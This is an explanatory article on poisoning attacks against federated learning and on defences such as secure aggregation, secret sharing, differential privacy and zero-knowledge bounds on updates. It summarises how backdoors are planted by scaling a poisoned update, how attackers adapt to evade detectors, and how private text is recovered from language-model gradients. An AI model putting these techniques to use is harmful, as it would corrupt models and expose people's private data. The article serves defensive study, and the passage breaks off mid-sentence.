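# Secure aggregation and cross-validation as defences against poisoning in federated and distributed learning

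## Distributed training, and how a contributor can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not share. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines the changes from many clients and sends out the improved model. Google's phone keyboard uses this method, and *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of privacy attacks on federated learning, also lists applications in health care and finance.

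Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot easily tell a client that trained honestly from one that is poisoning the model, meaning corrupting it through its contribution to the training. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' contributions. It protects clients from the server, but it defends against poisoning only when combined with checks that work on hidden contributions. Cross-validation judges a contribution by how well a model built from it performs on data from elsewhere.

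### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm comes from a group at Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the model's parameters $w_t$, a long list of numbers. It picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$, which holds $n_k$ training examples, splits them into small batches and for each batch $b$ takes a step of gradient descent,

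$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b),$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error on the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After a fixed number of passes over its data the client has parameters of its own, $w_{t+1}^k$. The difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is the client's update. The server then takes an average of the updates, weighted by how much data each client has:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n} \Delta_k,$$

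with $n$ the number of examples that the selected clients hold between them. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

A client can take many training steps before it sends its update. With 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes, it takes 240. Averaging models after so much separate training would not give a usable model if the clients began from different random parameters. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models with different starting points and got a bad model. When the two models shared a starting point, their average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Federated averaging gives every client the same starting point in every round. If a client takes only one step, using all its data at once, the update is the gradient multiplied by $-\eta$. Much of the research on privacy attacks assumes this case.

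Distributed training in a data centre also uses many machines that compute in parallel, and the system averages their results, but one operator runs all the machines and holds all the data. Even if the data came from thousands of outside sources, such as scraped web pages or bought collections, the operator computes every gradient itself and can read a suspicious example, delete it or train again without it. An outside contributor to such a pool controls only some of the examples. In federated learning the contributor also runs part of the training, on a machine that the operator cannot inspect, so the server cannot verify even the $n_k$ that the client reports.

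The operator of a data centre can also shuffle the pool so that each machine gets a representative sample, but phones hold whatever their owners typed or photographed. McMahan and colleagues call data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when the error measured on one client's data may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error over everyone's. Updates from honest clients then differ, sometimes by a lot. A server that discards unusual updates will discard those from honest people with unusual data, and learning from such people was a large part of the reason for training on their devices.

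### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In data poisoning, a malicious client corrupts its training examples, for instance by swapping their labels, and then follows the training procedure correctly. This attack also works when training data is pooled in one place. In model poisoning, the client sends a crafted update that need not come from any training data. The term goes back to *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), in which the attacker controls the local data and training procedure, can alter the parameters before sending them, and can change tactics from round to round. Model poisoning is broader than data poisoning, since a client that can send any update can also send one produced by training on bad data. In the threat model of *FLAegis* (2025), a defence framework, malicious clients can see one another's updates but not those of honest clients.

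Attackers also differ in their goals. Some want to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop it from learning, which an operator with a decent test set will notice. Others want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label green cars as birds and a word predictor finish a certain sentence with a certain brand name, while both models did their ordinary tasks as well as before. A test set with hardly any green cars will not expose the image classifier's backdoor.

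If the server simply averages what clients send, one client can move the average to any value it wants. Suppose the model has a single parameter, and ten clients with equal amounts of data each send one number. Nine honest clients send values between 0.8 and 1.2 that add up to 9. If the tenth is honest and sends 1, the average is 1. If the tenth wants the average to be −5, it sends 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59, and the server computes (9 − 59)/10 = −5. To get an average of 100, it would send 991. The attacker doesn't need to know the others' values exactly. If it guesses that they add up to 8 and sends −58, the average is −4.9, because averaging divides the error in the guess by ten. The attacker can do the same calculation separately for each of a real model's millions of parameters.

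If the server rejects any value outside the range from −2 to 2, the tenth client can pull the average no lower than 0.7 and push it no higher than 1.1. Many defences therefore start by limiting the size of an update, or replace the average with an outlier-resistant rule such as the median.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues applied the unbounded version to whole networks and called it model replacement. The attacker first trains a model that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor. In their set-up the server multiplied the sum of the updates by 1/100, so the attacker multiplied its own update by 100 before sending it. Late in training the honest updates roughly cancel out, so the new global model is close to the attacker's. One malicious client, selected in one round, immediately raised backdoor accuracy on images to almost 100 per cent without changing accuracy on the main task.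 Data poisoning without the scaling failed in the same single-round test. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, explains that averaging over many users dilutes any one contribution of ordinary size.

In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 clients, 8 malicious clients were enough to reach 50 per cent backdoor accuracy over repeated rounds. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many malicious clients data poisoning would have needed: 400 in the introduction, and 2.5 per cent, which would be 2,000, in the results section. Both are far more than 8. The networks were small, with 2.7 and 10 million parameters, but the scaling argument does not depend on model size.

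A limit on the size of an update is not a sufficient defence, because the attacker may know about it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested an attacker who scales the update only up to the permitted size, and another who adds to the training objective a penalty for looking abnormal to the server's detector. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence are called adaptive, and a defence that has not faced them has not been tested very hard.

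### Why the updates need hiding

Updates reveal the data behind them, which is a reason not to let the server inspect each one closely, even though the risk of poisoning seems to call for it. In a footnote, McMahan and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model has separate parameters for each word and the client sends a single plain gradient. The non-zero entries then correspond exactly to the words the user typed.

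For other models the attacker has to work backwards. It knows the parameters $w_t$ and it has the gradient that a client computed from a private batch $B^*$. It makes up a random batch $B$, computes the gradient that this batch would have produced, measures the distance $D$ between the two, and adjusts $B$ to shrink it. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) writes the search as

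$$\arg\min_{B} \; D\big(\nabla \mathcal{L}(B),\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(B^*)\big).$$

For text, $B$ consists of continuous vectors, which the attacker converts at the end to the nearest tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's vocabulary.

Matching whole gradients is slow and unreliable on modern language models, so recent attacks use the gradient's algebraic structure instead. In a transformer, the gradient of certain layers is a product, and one of its factors is the layer's inputs. If the batch has fewer tokens than the model has internal dimensions, the gradient therefore confines those inputs to a small subspace. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) search for token vectors that lie in this subspace at layer after layer. They tested the attack on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a Google model with about four billion parameters, using gradients from small batches of Wikipedia text cut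 to 16 tokens per sequence. They scored the reconstructions with ROUGE-1, which measures token overlap with the original and gives 100 for a perfect match. The attack scored 98.8 for a single sequence and 92.2 for batches of eight, leaving out each sequence's last token, which the gradient does not determine. When they added random noise to the gradients, the scores fell to 71.1 and 19.4 at the highest noise level in the attack tests. In a separate fine-tuning test, noise of that size barely affected the model's accuracy.

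Kalikman and colleagues assume a server that sees one client's gradient by itself. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) describe an attack by an ordinary client that follows the rules and never sees another client's individual gradient. The attacker receives the model before and after a round, works out the average gradient from the difference, and subtracts its own share. This leaves a mixture of the gradients from the other clients' sentences. The attacker first identifies which tokens occurred, then uses the language model itself to assemble them into candidate sentences. It computes the gradient each candidate would have produced and checks whether that gradient appears in the mixture at one consistent strength. It then subtracts the gradients of the sentences that pass and repeats the process on the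 remainder, where fainter sentences can now be detected.

In the paper's main breakdown of the method, four clients each contributed 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens to the training of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The attacker recovered 100 of the 128 sentences word for word, with no false ones. It recovered 51 in the first pass and 49 in the passes after subtraction. The paper's headline recovery rate is 80.2 per cent, for mixtures with up to four times as many tokens as the model has internal dimensions. On smaller mixtures, of 256 and 1,024 tokens, the attack recovered between 84.4 and 100 per cent of the sentences. In the same tests, earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly, including *SOMP* (2026), which was built for aggregated gradients.

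Recovery falls towards zero as the mixture grows. With up to 96 tokens per sentence, a third of the sentences the attack accepted were wrong, so the abstract's claim of 100 per cent precision does not hold for long texts. The full method also relies on a particular arrangement of the network's layers. On GPT-2, which lacks this arrangement, a reduced version got 38 of its 57 accepted sentences right. Limiting the size of the gradients made no difference, but random noise stopped the attack at every level tried. However, in experiments by Kalikman and colleagues, the slightest noise also stopped the older attack DAGER, while their own attack could still recover the text.

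Du and colleagues are more sceptical of this line of work. They found that reconstruction gets harder with every additional local step, succeeds only early in training, and can be prevented by simple measures such as rounding the gradients to fewer digits. They thought the danger to language models was limited. The 2026 papers cast doubt on part of this, since Kalikman and colleagues still recover text from rounded gradients, and Shrikanth and colleagues found no change in recovery across 20 combinations of local steps and learning rates. Both teams got their best results on little text, though, and a client that trains on thousands of messages is probably much safer than one that trains on eight. But a system has to protect the client with eight messages too, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey of the field, states that plain federated learning offers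 no formal guarantee of privacy.

### Whom a defence has to trust

Claims of security in this field depend on assumptions about who cheats and how. An honest-but-curious server, which *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) calls "semi-honest", follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server may also depart from the protocol, for example by sending clients a doctored model whose gradients reveal more than usual, although clients who examine the model may notice. The same distinction applies to clients. The attacker studied by Shrikanth and colleagues is honest-but-curious, while a poisoner who crafts updates is malicious. A client that may deviate from the protocol in any way is called Byzantine.

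Cheating parties can also collude by pooling what they know. If a server learns only the sum of ten updates but nine of the clients are working with it, it can subtract their updates to recover the tenth. Privacy guarantees for sums therefore hold only up to a stated number of colluding parties. *No Vandalism* (2024), a typical design, assumes a curious server, and its guarantee holds only if that server colludes with no client and at most *t* − 1 malicious clients collude with one another, where *t* is the number of clients who must cooperate to reconstruct a secret.

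Such counts mean little if one attacker can pose as many clients. *BaFFLe* (2020), a defence against backdoors, observes that federated learning lets any device join. Suppose the attacker controls four of the ten clients in the earlier example, where the server limits updates to between −2 and 2. If the six honest clients send 1 each and the attacker's four send −2 each, the average is (6 − 8)/10 = −0.2, and the model moves in the wrong direction although every update was within bounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues similarly split a poisoned update into parts that add up to the whole when the server picked several of their malicious clients at once. Fake clients also threaten privacy. A malicious server that enrols nine fake clients beside one real one sees the same information as the server with nine accomplices.

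### Inspection against privacy

The server has to see a client's update to judge it, but protecting the client requires hiding that update from the server. *BaFFLe* states that it is impossible to prevent malicious clients from submitting poisoned updates without inspecting individual updates, and that inspection is incompatible with secure aggregation. *SAFELearning* (2021) makes the same point about existing detectors, which compare the lengths or angles of updates and need each one in readable form.

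Secure aggregation prioritises privacy. Clients add random masks to their updates, and the masks cancel when the server sums them. On its own, this does not stop poisoning. In the example with ten clients, the server gets a total of −50 and an average of −5 whether or not it can read the individual updates. If it could read them, it would see a −59 among values near 1 and could drop it. With masked updates, it sees only a strange total and cannot tell which client caused it, and after a well-made backdoor even the total may look normal. The server can still discard the round, but it then loses nine honest contributions as well, and an attacker who keeps returning can halt training.

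## How secure aggregation adds up updates that the server cannot read

Most later work builds on a masking protocol from Google, which Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) presented in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They designed it for phones, which use metered bandwidth, cannot contact one another directly and often go offline partway through a round. The protocol is a form of multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties jointly compute a result, here a sum, from private inputs and learn nothing beyond that result.

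### Masks that cancel

Each client first rounds its update to whole numbers from a fixed range. All further arithmetic is modulo $R$, so only the remainder after division by $R$ is kept. $R$ has to exceed the largest possible total, or the sum would wrap around. If the server wants a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples $n_k$ and appends $n_k$ as one more entry. The server then divides the total of the weighted updates by the total number of examples.

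Suppose three clients hold the numbers 5, 7 and 9, and $R$ is 100. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask: 30 for clients 1 and 2, 44 for clients 1 and 3, and 81 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair the lower-numbered client adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{client 1 sends}\quad & 5 + 30 + 44 = 79\\
\text{client 2 sends}\quad & 7 - 30 + 81 = 58\\
\text{client 3 sends}\quad & 9 - 44 - 81 = -116 \equiv 84 \pmod{100}
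\end{aligned}$$

The server adds 79, 58 and 84 and gets 221, which leaves 21 modulo 100. That is 5 + 7 + 9. In general, client $u$ with input $x_u$ sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v > u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v < u} s_{v,u} \pmod R,$$

where $s_{u,v}$ is the mask that clients $u$ and $v$ share. Every mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus.

The server cannot work out the inputs from the three messages, because any inputs that add up to 21 could have produced them. For example, inputs of 20, 1 and 0 with masks of 0, 59 and 57 would also have produced 79, 58 and 84. Since all masks are equally likely, the messages give the server no reason to prefer one set of inputs to the other. The same holds for any number of clients and for vectors of any length.

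A real mask has as many entries as the model has parameters, so sending one to every other client would take far too much bandwidth. Each pair of clients therefore agrees only on a short seed, using Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Client $u$ picks a secret number $a_u$ and publishes $g^{a_u}$, where $g$ is a public element of a group in which nobody knows how to recover the exponent efficiently. Client $v$ does the same with $a_v$. Each client raises the other's public value to the power of its own secret number, which gives both of them $g^{a_u a_v}$. The server relays the public values but cannot compute this shared value from them. The two clients hash it into a seed, and a pseudorandom generator expands the seed into a full-length mask. Privacy now depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that the key agreement and the generator are hard to break.

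When relaying the keys, a malicious server could still send a client public keys that it made up, and so impersonate all the other clients. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assume a public-key infrastructure, a register of identities that lets clients check each other's signatures. This stops the server from impersonating registered clients, but it does not help if the server can register many phones of its own.

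### When a client drops out

If client 3 loses its connection before sending anything, the server has only 79 and 58, which add up to 37 modulo 100. The correct total for the remaining clients is 12. The extra 25 is the sum, modulo 100, of the masks 44 and 81, which client 3's masked update would have cancelled. The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for the seeds they share with client 3, but one of them might drop out before replying, which would require another recovery round, and so on.

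The protocol avoids this with secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. In Shamir's scheme, the owner of a secret chooses a random polynomial of degree $t-1$ whose value at zero is the secret, and gives each of $n$ parties the polynomial's value at a different point. Any $t$ of these values determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, but $t-1$ values are compatible with every possible secret.

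With $t = 2$ the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose client 3's secret key is 40 and it picks the line $40 + 17x$, working modulo the prime 101. The shares at the points 1, 2 and 3 are 57, 74 and 91. If clients 1 and 2 later hand over 57 and 74, those shares show that the line rises by 17 from one point to the next, so its value at zero is 57 − 17 = 40. Client 1 can't work out the key from 57 alone, because a line through that point could start from any secret.

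All clients share their mask keys in this way before anyone sends an update. If client 3 drops out, the server collects two shares, rebuilds client 3's key, recomputes the masks 44 and 81 and subtracts them. More clients can drop out during the recovery as long as $t$ remain.

However, client 3 may only have been slow. If its 84 arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server can compute 84 + 44 + 81 = 209 ≡ 9, which is client 3's private input. A malicious server could get the same result by falsely declaring that client 3 had dropped out. So each client also adds a personal mask, which it does not send to anyone directly, and splits that mask's seed into shares as well. With personal masks of 12, 65 and 33, the clients send 91, 23 and 17. If client 3 drops out, the server has 91 + 23 ≡ 14. It rebuilds client 3's pairwise masks and the personal masks of clients 1 and 2, subtracts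 44 + 81 + 12 + 65 = 202, and gets 12, the sum of the two remaining inputs. If client 3's 17 then arrives, the server can reduce it only to 42, which is 9 plus a personal mask that the server does not know.

For each client, the server may ask for shares of either the mask key or the personal seed, and an honest client never hands over both. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) notes that this protects privacy only if the server tells every client the same thing about who has dropped out. A malicious server can tell half the clients that client 3 has dropped out and the other half that it has not, then collect shares of client 3's mask key from the first half and shares of its personal seed from the second.

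Against such a server Bonawitz and colleagues add a further round, in which every client signs the list of survivors it received. Clients release shares only after they have seen at least $t$ signatures on that same list. Suppose $c$ of the $n$ clients collude with the server. They will sign two different lists, but an honest client signs only one, so getting $t$ signatures on both lists takes $2(t-c)$ honest clients. Only $n-c$ exist, and the attack fails whenever

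$$2t > n + c.$$

With 1,000 clients, a threshold of 667 satisfies this for up to 333 colluders. It also allows 333 clients to drop out, and the server's total always includes at least 334 honest updates. A higher threshold would tolerate more colluders but fewer dropouts.

Secure aggregation increases bandwidth modestly. For about a thousand clients and a million 16-bit parameters, Bonawitz and colleagues calculate that each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Dropouts increase the server's work much more. In a simulation with 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, the server needed 4.9 seconds of computing if everyone stayed, 181 seconds if 10 per cent left, and 414 seconds if 30 per cent left. The server has to regenerate the mask that each missing client shared with each survivor, which means 100 × 900 = 90,000 masks when 10 per cent leave. These are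 single-threaded timings from 2017, but the number of masks is the same on any machine, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) also treats reconstructing them as the main obstacle to larger groups.

### Sharing masks with fewer clients

*Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (2020) describes a protocol in which each client shares masks and secrets with only a small random set of neighbours, whose number grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. If each of 1,000 clients has 40 neighbours and 100 clients drop out, the server has to regenerate at most 4,000 pairwise masks, compared with 90,000 if every pair of clients shared a mask.

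In exchange, each client's privacy depends on its neighbours. If enough of them collude with the server, they can rebuild both of the client's secrets, although random selection makes this unlikely while most clients are honest. The graph of neighbours must also stay connected. If it splits into two parts with no masks between them, the masks cancel within each part and the server learns two smaller sums. According to *Flamingo* (Ma, Woods and colleagues, 2023), a malicious server can force such a split and obtain separate sums for two subsets of 5,000 clients when a fifth of the clients drop out and a fifth are corrupt.

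The sparse protocol still takes six round trips between server and clients when it has to withstand a malicious server, and the server waits for slow clients on each trip. Clients also need new secrets every round. If the server rebuilt a client's mask key after a dropout and the client used that key again, the server could remove that client's pairwise masks in the next round.

### Committees of helpers

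Flamingo gives the recovery work to a small committee of randomly chosen clients, 60 in the main tests. Each member holds a share of one decryption key. Every client sends its masked update, the encrypted seeds of its pairwise masks, and shares of its personal seed for the committee, and can then go offline. The committee members sign a common list of who is online and help the server recover one kind of seed, pairwise or personal, for each client. Each pair of clients derives a new seed every round from a long-term secret and the round number, so they don't need to repeat the setup.

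A sum takes three round trips, only one of which involves all the clients. In a simulated network, training on handwritten characters took about 40 minutes, compared with roughly three and a half hours with the sparse protocol. The gain comes from less waiting. For a single sum over 1,000 clients, the server spent longer computing in the reconstruction step, at 2.30 seconds compared with 0.76 seconds for the sparse protocol.

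The committee is a more concentrated target than a thousand clients. The proof requires the corrupt share of the committee plus twice the share that drops out to be less than a third. A larger corrupt group could decrypt the seeds of everyone in the round. The server therefore must not choose the members, so Ma and colleagues select them using a public source of randomness. Within these limits, a malicious server gets one sum per round. At the rates that let the server get two sums from the sparse protocol, this single sum covers at least 60 per cent of the selected clients.

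Two recent systems reduce the work further. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Aion*, give each client a single mask, computed by a function $F$ with the property

$$F(m_1, r) + F(m_2, r) \approx F(m_1 + m_2, r).$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are two clients' long-term secrets and $r$ is the round number. A correction step handles the small error. Each client splits its secret into shares once and distributes them among a group of aggregators. In every round, the aggregators add up the shares they hold for the clients that are online and reconstruct only the total secret. They use it to compute the total mask, which they subtract from the sum of the masked updates. Since nobody reconstructs an individual mask, an update that arrives late stays hidden and can be included in a later sum.

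With 4,096 clients and 8 aggregators, Aion ran 564 times as fast as Flamingo and sent 98 per cent less data. But if enough of the eight aggregators collude, they can rebuild a client's secret and unmask its updates from every round it joined. A client's secret can also be exposed when two rounds have the same clients except for one, because subtracting one round's total secret from the other's gives that client's secret. Liu and colleagues offer a variant in which the aggregators reconstruct the total mask directly and never see the total secret.

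*DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) uses no masks. Clients secret-share their updates instead, and a committee of other clients adds the shares. With the inputs 5, 7 and 9 again, the clients might choose the lines $5 + 2x$, $7 + 10x$ and $9 + 4x$. The committee member at point 1 receives 7, 17 and 13 and reports their sum, 37. The member at point 2 receives 9, 27 and 17 and reports 53. The server draws the line through 37 and 53, which rises by 16 per step, and finds the total of the inputs at zero, 37 − 16 = 21. No one has seen an input, and a client that drops out before the committee starts adding leaves no shares behind. The real protocol packs many parameters into each polynomial to save bandwidth.

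Mehmood and colleagues report a 4.6-fold speed-up over the best earlier protocol with 100,000 clients and 100,000 parameters. They ran the computation on one machine and estimated the network time from typical 5G speeds. Their guarantee covers an honest-but-curious server that colludes with a limited fraction of the clients. Most of the burden falls on the committee. With a million clients and a million parameters, each member would download over 12 gigabytes per round at the fastest setting. A larger committee reduces this to about 269 megabytes and keeps a threefold speed-up. However, the download also grows in proportion to the model's size, and a million parameters is very small for a language model.

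Other designs mainly aim to remove the wait. In *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), each client sends a single message whenever it is ready, without coordinating with the others.

### Several servers, or an enclave

If an operator can find two servers that will not collude, the cryptography becomes very simple. A client with the number 5 picks a random number, say 62, sends it to server A, and sends 43 to server B, because 62 + 43 ≡ 5 modulo 100. The other clients split 7 into 18 and 89, and 9 into 90 and 19. Modulo 100, server A's total is 70 and server B's is 51, and together they make 21. Each server sees only random numbers. Clients need no keys for one another and can leave as soon as they have sent their shares. The servers can also check inputs before adding them. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol cannot do this.

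A client's update stays private even if every other client is malicious, as long as one of the two servers does not share its shares with the other. This separation is hard to arrange. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025) point out in *Armadillo* that a company running both servers would have to isolate them from each other, which they consider rarely realistic, and that servers run by outsiders bring engineering costs and operational risks.

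An enclave, or trusted execution environment, replaces the second operator with hardware. It is a protected area of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. When a program starts inside it, the chip signs a fingerprint of the code with a key that the manufacturer has certified. If this fingerprint matches that of the published program, the client encrypts its update so that only a key held inside the enclave can decrypt it. The program decrypts the updates, adds them and releases the total. No recovery step is needed when clients drop out. The program could also compare the updates and discard suspicious ones, which makes enclaves attractive as a defence against poisoning.

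A client that relies on an enclave has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. The server's owner controls the machine's power supply, memory bus and other programs, and the timing of a computation or its pattern of memory access can reveal what happens inside the enclave. Researchers have extracted secrets from commercial enclaves in these ways more than once. A masking protocol has no comparable single point of failure, but it can compute only the sum and requires more messages.

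### What the sum gives away

None of these systems hides what the server can infer from the total. Bonawitz and colleagues note that if a model has separate parameters for each word, the sum still reveals that somebody in the group typed a certain word, though not who. If the word is an unusual surname, that may be enough to identify the person.

The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues worked on such totals. Masks would not have hindered it, because they cancel out when the updates are added up, but random noise did stop it.

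An attacker may also want to learn only whether a particular record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's patients, confirming that a person's record was included reveals a diagnosis. The attacker computes the gradient $g$ that the record would produce and takes its inner product with the total. In a model with many parameters, the gradients of unrelated records are often nearly perpendicular to $g$ and add little to the result. If the record was included, its gradient adds about $\lVert g \rVert^2$, which stands out when the group is small. Shrikanth and colleagues used a related check on their candidate sentences.

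A malicious server can go further and choose what the sum contains. It sends clients 1 and 2 models designed to make their updates cancel, say 5 and −5, and sends client 3 the real one. The sum is then 9, client 3's private update, although every client has followed the masking protocol. In *Flamingo*, Ma and colleagues describe a remedy in which each client mixes a hash of the model it received into the seeds of its pairwise masks. If clients 1 and 3 have different models, they derive different masks, which no longer cancel, and the server gets a random number. They say that this adds no overhead. In Aion, the aggregators instead agree on the model by a vote before the clients use it. Both methods ensure that everyone trains the same model, but a doctored model that the server sends to everyone passes the hash check.

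### Adding noise before the sum

The general remedy for leakage from the sum is differential privacy, which limits how much one participant's data can change the output. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one participant's data, and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

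Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that the output looks almost the same whether or not the participant took part, which limits membership inference. Let $S$ be the set of outputs that lead an attacker to say that a person took part. If the attacker wrongly says this of 1 per cent of the people who were not in the data, then with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it can say it of at most 1.65 per cent of those who were, plus $\delta$. The bound holds for any possible attack on the output.

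To achieve it, each client first shortens its update to a maximum length, so that replacing one client's update can move the sum by at most some distance $s$. Random noise from a normal distribution then goes into every entry of the sum. For $\varepsilon$ below 1, a sufficient standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{s}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}.$$

If each update has length at most 1, then $s$ is 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 19.4.

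Without secure aggregation, clients that do not trust the server must each add the full noise, with standard deviation 19.4, to their own update before sending it. With 1,024 clients, the summed noise then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1024} = 32$ times 19.4, or about 620. With secure aggregation, each client can add noise with a standard deviation of only 19.4/32, about 0.6, before adding the masks. This is too little to protect a single update, but the server sees only the sum, where the combined noise has the required standard deviation of 19.4. Bonawitz and colleagues derive the same 32-fold gain in precision for groups of this size.

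A client that drops out adds no noise, and one that colludes with the server can omit its noise or reveal it, so every client has to add extra to compensate. In the earlier example with 1,000 clients and a threshold of 667, only 334 honest updates are certain to be in the sum. Each client should therefore add enough noise for 334 clients to reach the target, about 1.7 times as much as if all 1,000 were reliable.

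Even then, in a model with 100,000 parameters, the noise in the average over 1,024 clients is about six times as long as the longest permitted update. Averaging over more clients reduces the noise, and some of it cancels out over many rounds, but each round also weakens the privacy guarantee. By the simplest accounting, ten rounds at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ give a total $\varepsilon$ of 5. Noise can also weaken a system's resistance to poisoning.

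An honest client can scale down its own update, and its privacy does not depend on whether other clients do the same. The quality of the model does depend on them, because the masks cancel regardless of what values a client submits. Bonawitz and colleagues conceded that a client that doubled its values would be hard to detect from the total. They considered requiring each client to prove that its hidden input was in range, but with the best methods they knew, a single proof would require more resources than the rest of the protocol. Later systems, including ACORN and Armadillo, have made these proofs much more efficient.

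## Proving that a hidden update stays within bounds

In the earlier example with ten clients, a limit on each number restricted the attacker's influence. When masks hide the numbers, the server can't tell a −59 from a 1, so it can't check that limit directly. With input validation, each client gives a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update meets a stated rule, and the server learns nothing else about the update.

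The rule usually limits the update's norm, a measure of its size. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. The update (3, −4) has an L2 norm of 5 and an L∞ norm of 4. In a model with a million parameters, an L∞ limit of 0.01 still allows an update with an L2 norm of 10, because 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. The server announces the limit $B$, and honest clients scale down any update that exceeds it.

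### How far bounded updates can move the model

Suppose that $m$ of the $n$ clients in a round are malicious and that every update has equal weight. Call the set of malicious clients $M$. A sum of vectors is never longer than the total of their lengths, so the malicious part of the average satisfies

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in M} \Delta_i \Big\rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in M} \lVert \Delta_i \rVert \;\le\; \frac{mB}{n}.$$

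With 50 malicious clients among 1,000, the limit is 0.05$B$, which they reach only if their updates all have the maximum length and point in the same direction. Under an L∞ bound, the same formula applies to each parameter separately. If 200 honest clients drop out, the malicious share rises to 50 in 800 and the limit to 0.0625$B$. In a weighted average, the server must also cap the number of examples a client can report, because otherwise one client could claim ten million.

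An attacker who returns every round can add these small pushes together. If nothing pushes back, 50 clients in 1,000 can move the model by $B$ in 20 rounds and by 10$B$ in 200. Usually something does push back, because honest clients train on the model they receive and correct its errors on their own data. As a simple model, suppose honest training undoes a fraction $k$ of the accumulated shift $d_t$ in each round. Then

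$$d_{t+1} = (1-k)\,d_t + 0.05B,$$

and the shift levels off at 0.05$B/k$. If honest clients undo a tenth of it per round, it never exceeds half of $B$. If they undo only a thousandth, it can eventually reach 50$B$. For behaviour that no honest client's data ever touches, $k$ is close to zero and the bound only slows the attacker down.

### Committing to an update

Before a client can prove anything about its update, it must publish a commitment, a value that hides the update but prevents the client from changing it later. A common kind, the Pedersen commitment, uses two public elements $g$ and $h$ of a large group. To commit to a number $v$, the client picks a random number $r$ and publishes $g^v h^r$.

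For example, with $g = 2$, $h = 3$ and arithmetic modulo 23, a client that commits to 3 using the random number 4 publishes $2^3 \cdot 3^4 = 648 \equiv 4$. The server can't tell that the client committed to 3, because committing to 0 with the random number 3 gives the same result, $2^0 \cdot 3^3 = 27 \equiv 4$. In a group this small, the client could also find this second solution and later claim to have committed to 0. In a real group, with about $2^{252}$ elements, finding a second solution would mean solving the same hard problem that protects the key agreement in secure aggregation.

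Multiplying these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, without opening any of them. A commitment to 5 with the random number 2 is $2^5 \cdot 3^2 = 288 \equiv 12$. Multiplying it by the earlier commitment, 4, gives 4 × 12 = 48 ≡ 2, which is also the commitment to 8 with the random number 6. The server can therefore combine commitments from many clients into a commitment to the sum of their values. With a separate public element for each parameter, a client can also commit to an entire update with a single 32-byte group element.

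### Proving that the update is short

To prove an upper limit, the client can use a theorem of Lagrange, that every non-negative whole number is a sum of four squares. In *Armadillo*, Ma and colleagues have the client find whole numbers $a_1, \dots, a_4$ such that

$$\lVert x \rVert^2 + a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2 + a_4^2 = B^2,$$

where $x$ is the update after rounding to whole numbers. Suppose $B$ is 10 and the update is (3, −5, 6). Its squared length is 70, and the missing 30 is $5^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 + 0^2$. If the update were (3, −5, 9), its squared length would be 115, and no squares could bring that down to 100.

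The client now has to prove this equation without revealing the numbers in it. It joins the update and the four extra numbers into one vector $v$ and has to show that the inner product $\langle v, v \rangle$ equals $B^2$. It commits to $v$, to two random vectors $d_a$ and $d_b$, and to the numbers $t_1 = \langle v, d_b \rangle + \langle d_a, v \rangle$ and $t_2 = \langle d_a, d_b \rangle$. Only then does it receive a random challenge $\chi$. In a simple version of the proof, it reveals $w_a = v + \chi d_a$ and $w_b = v + \chi d_b$, and the server checks that

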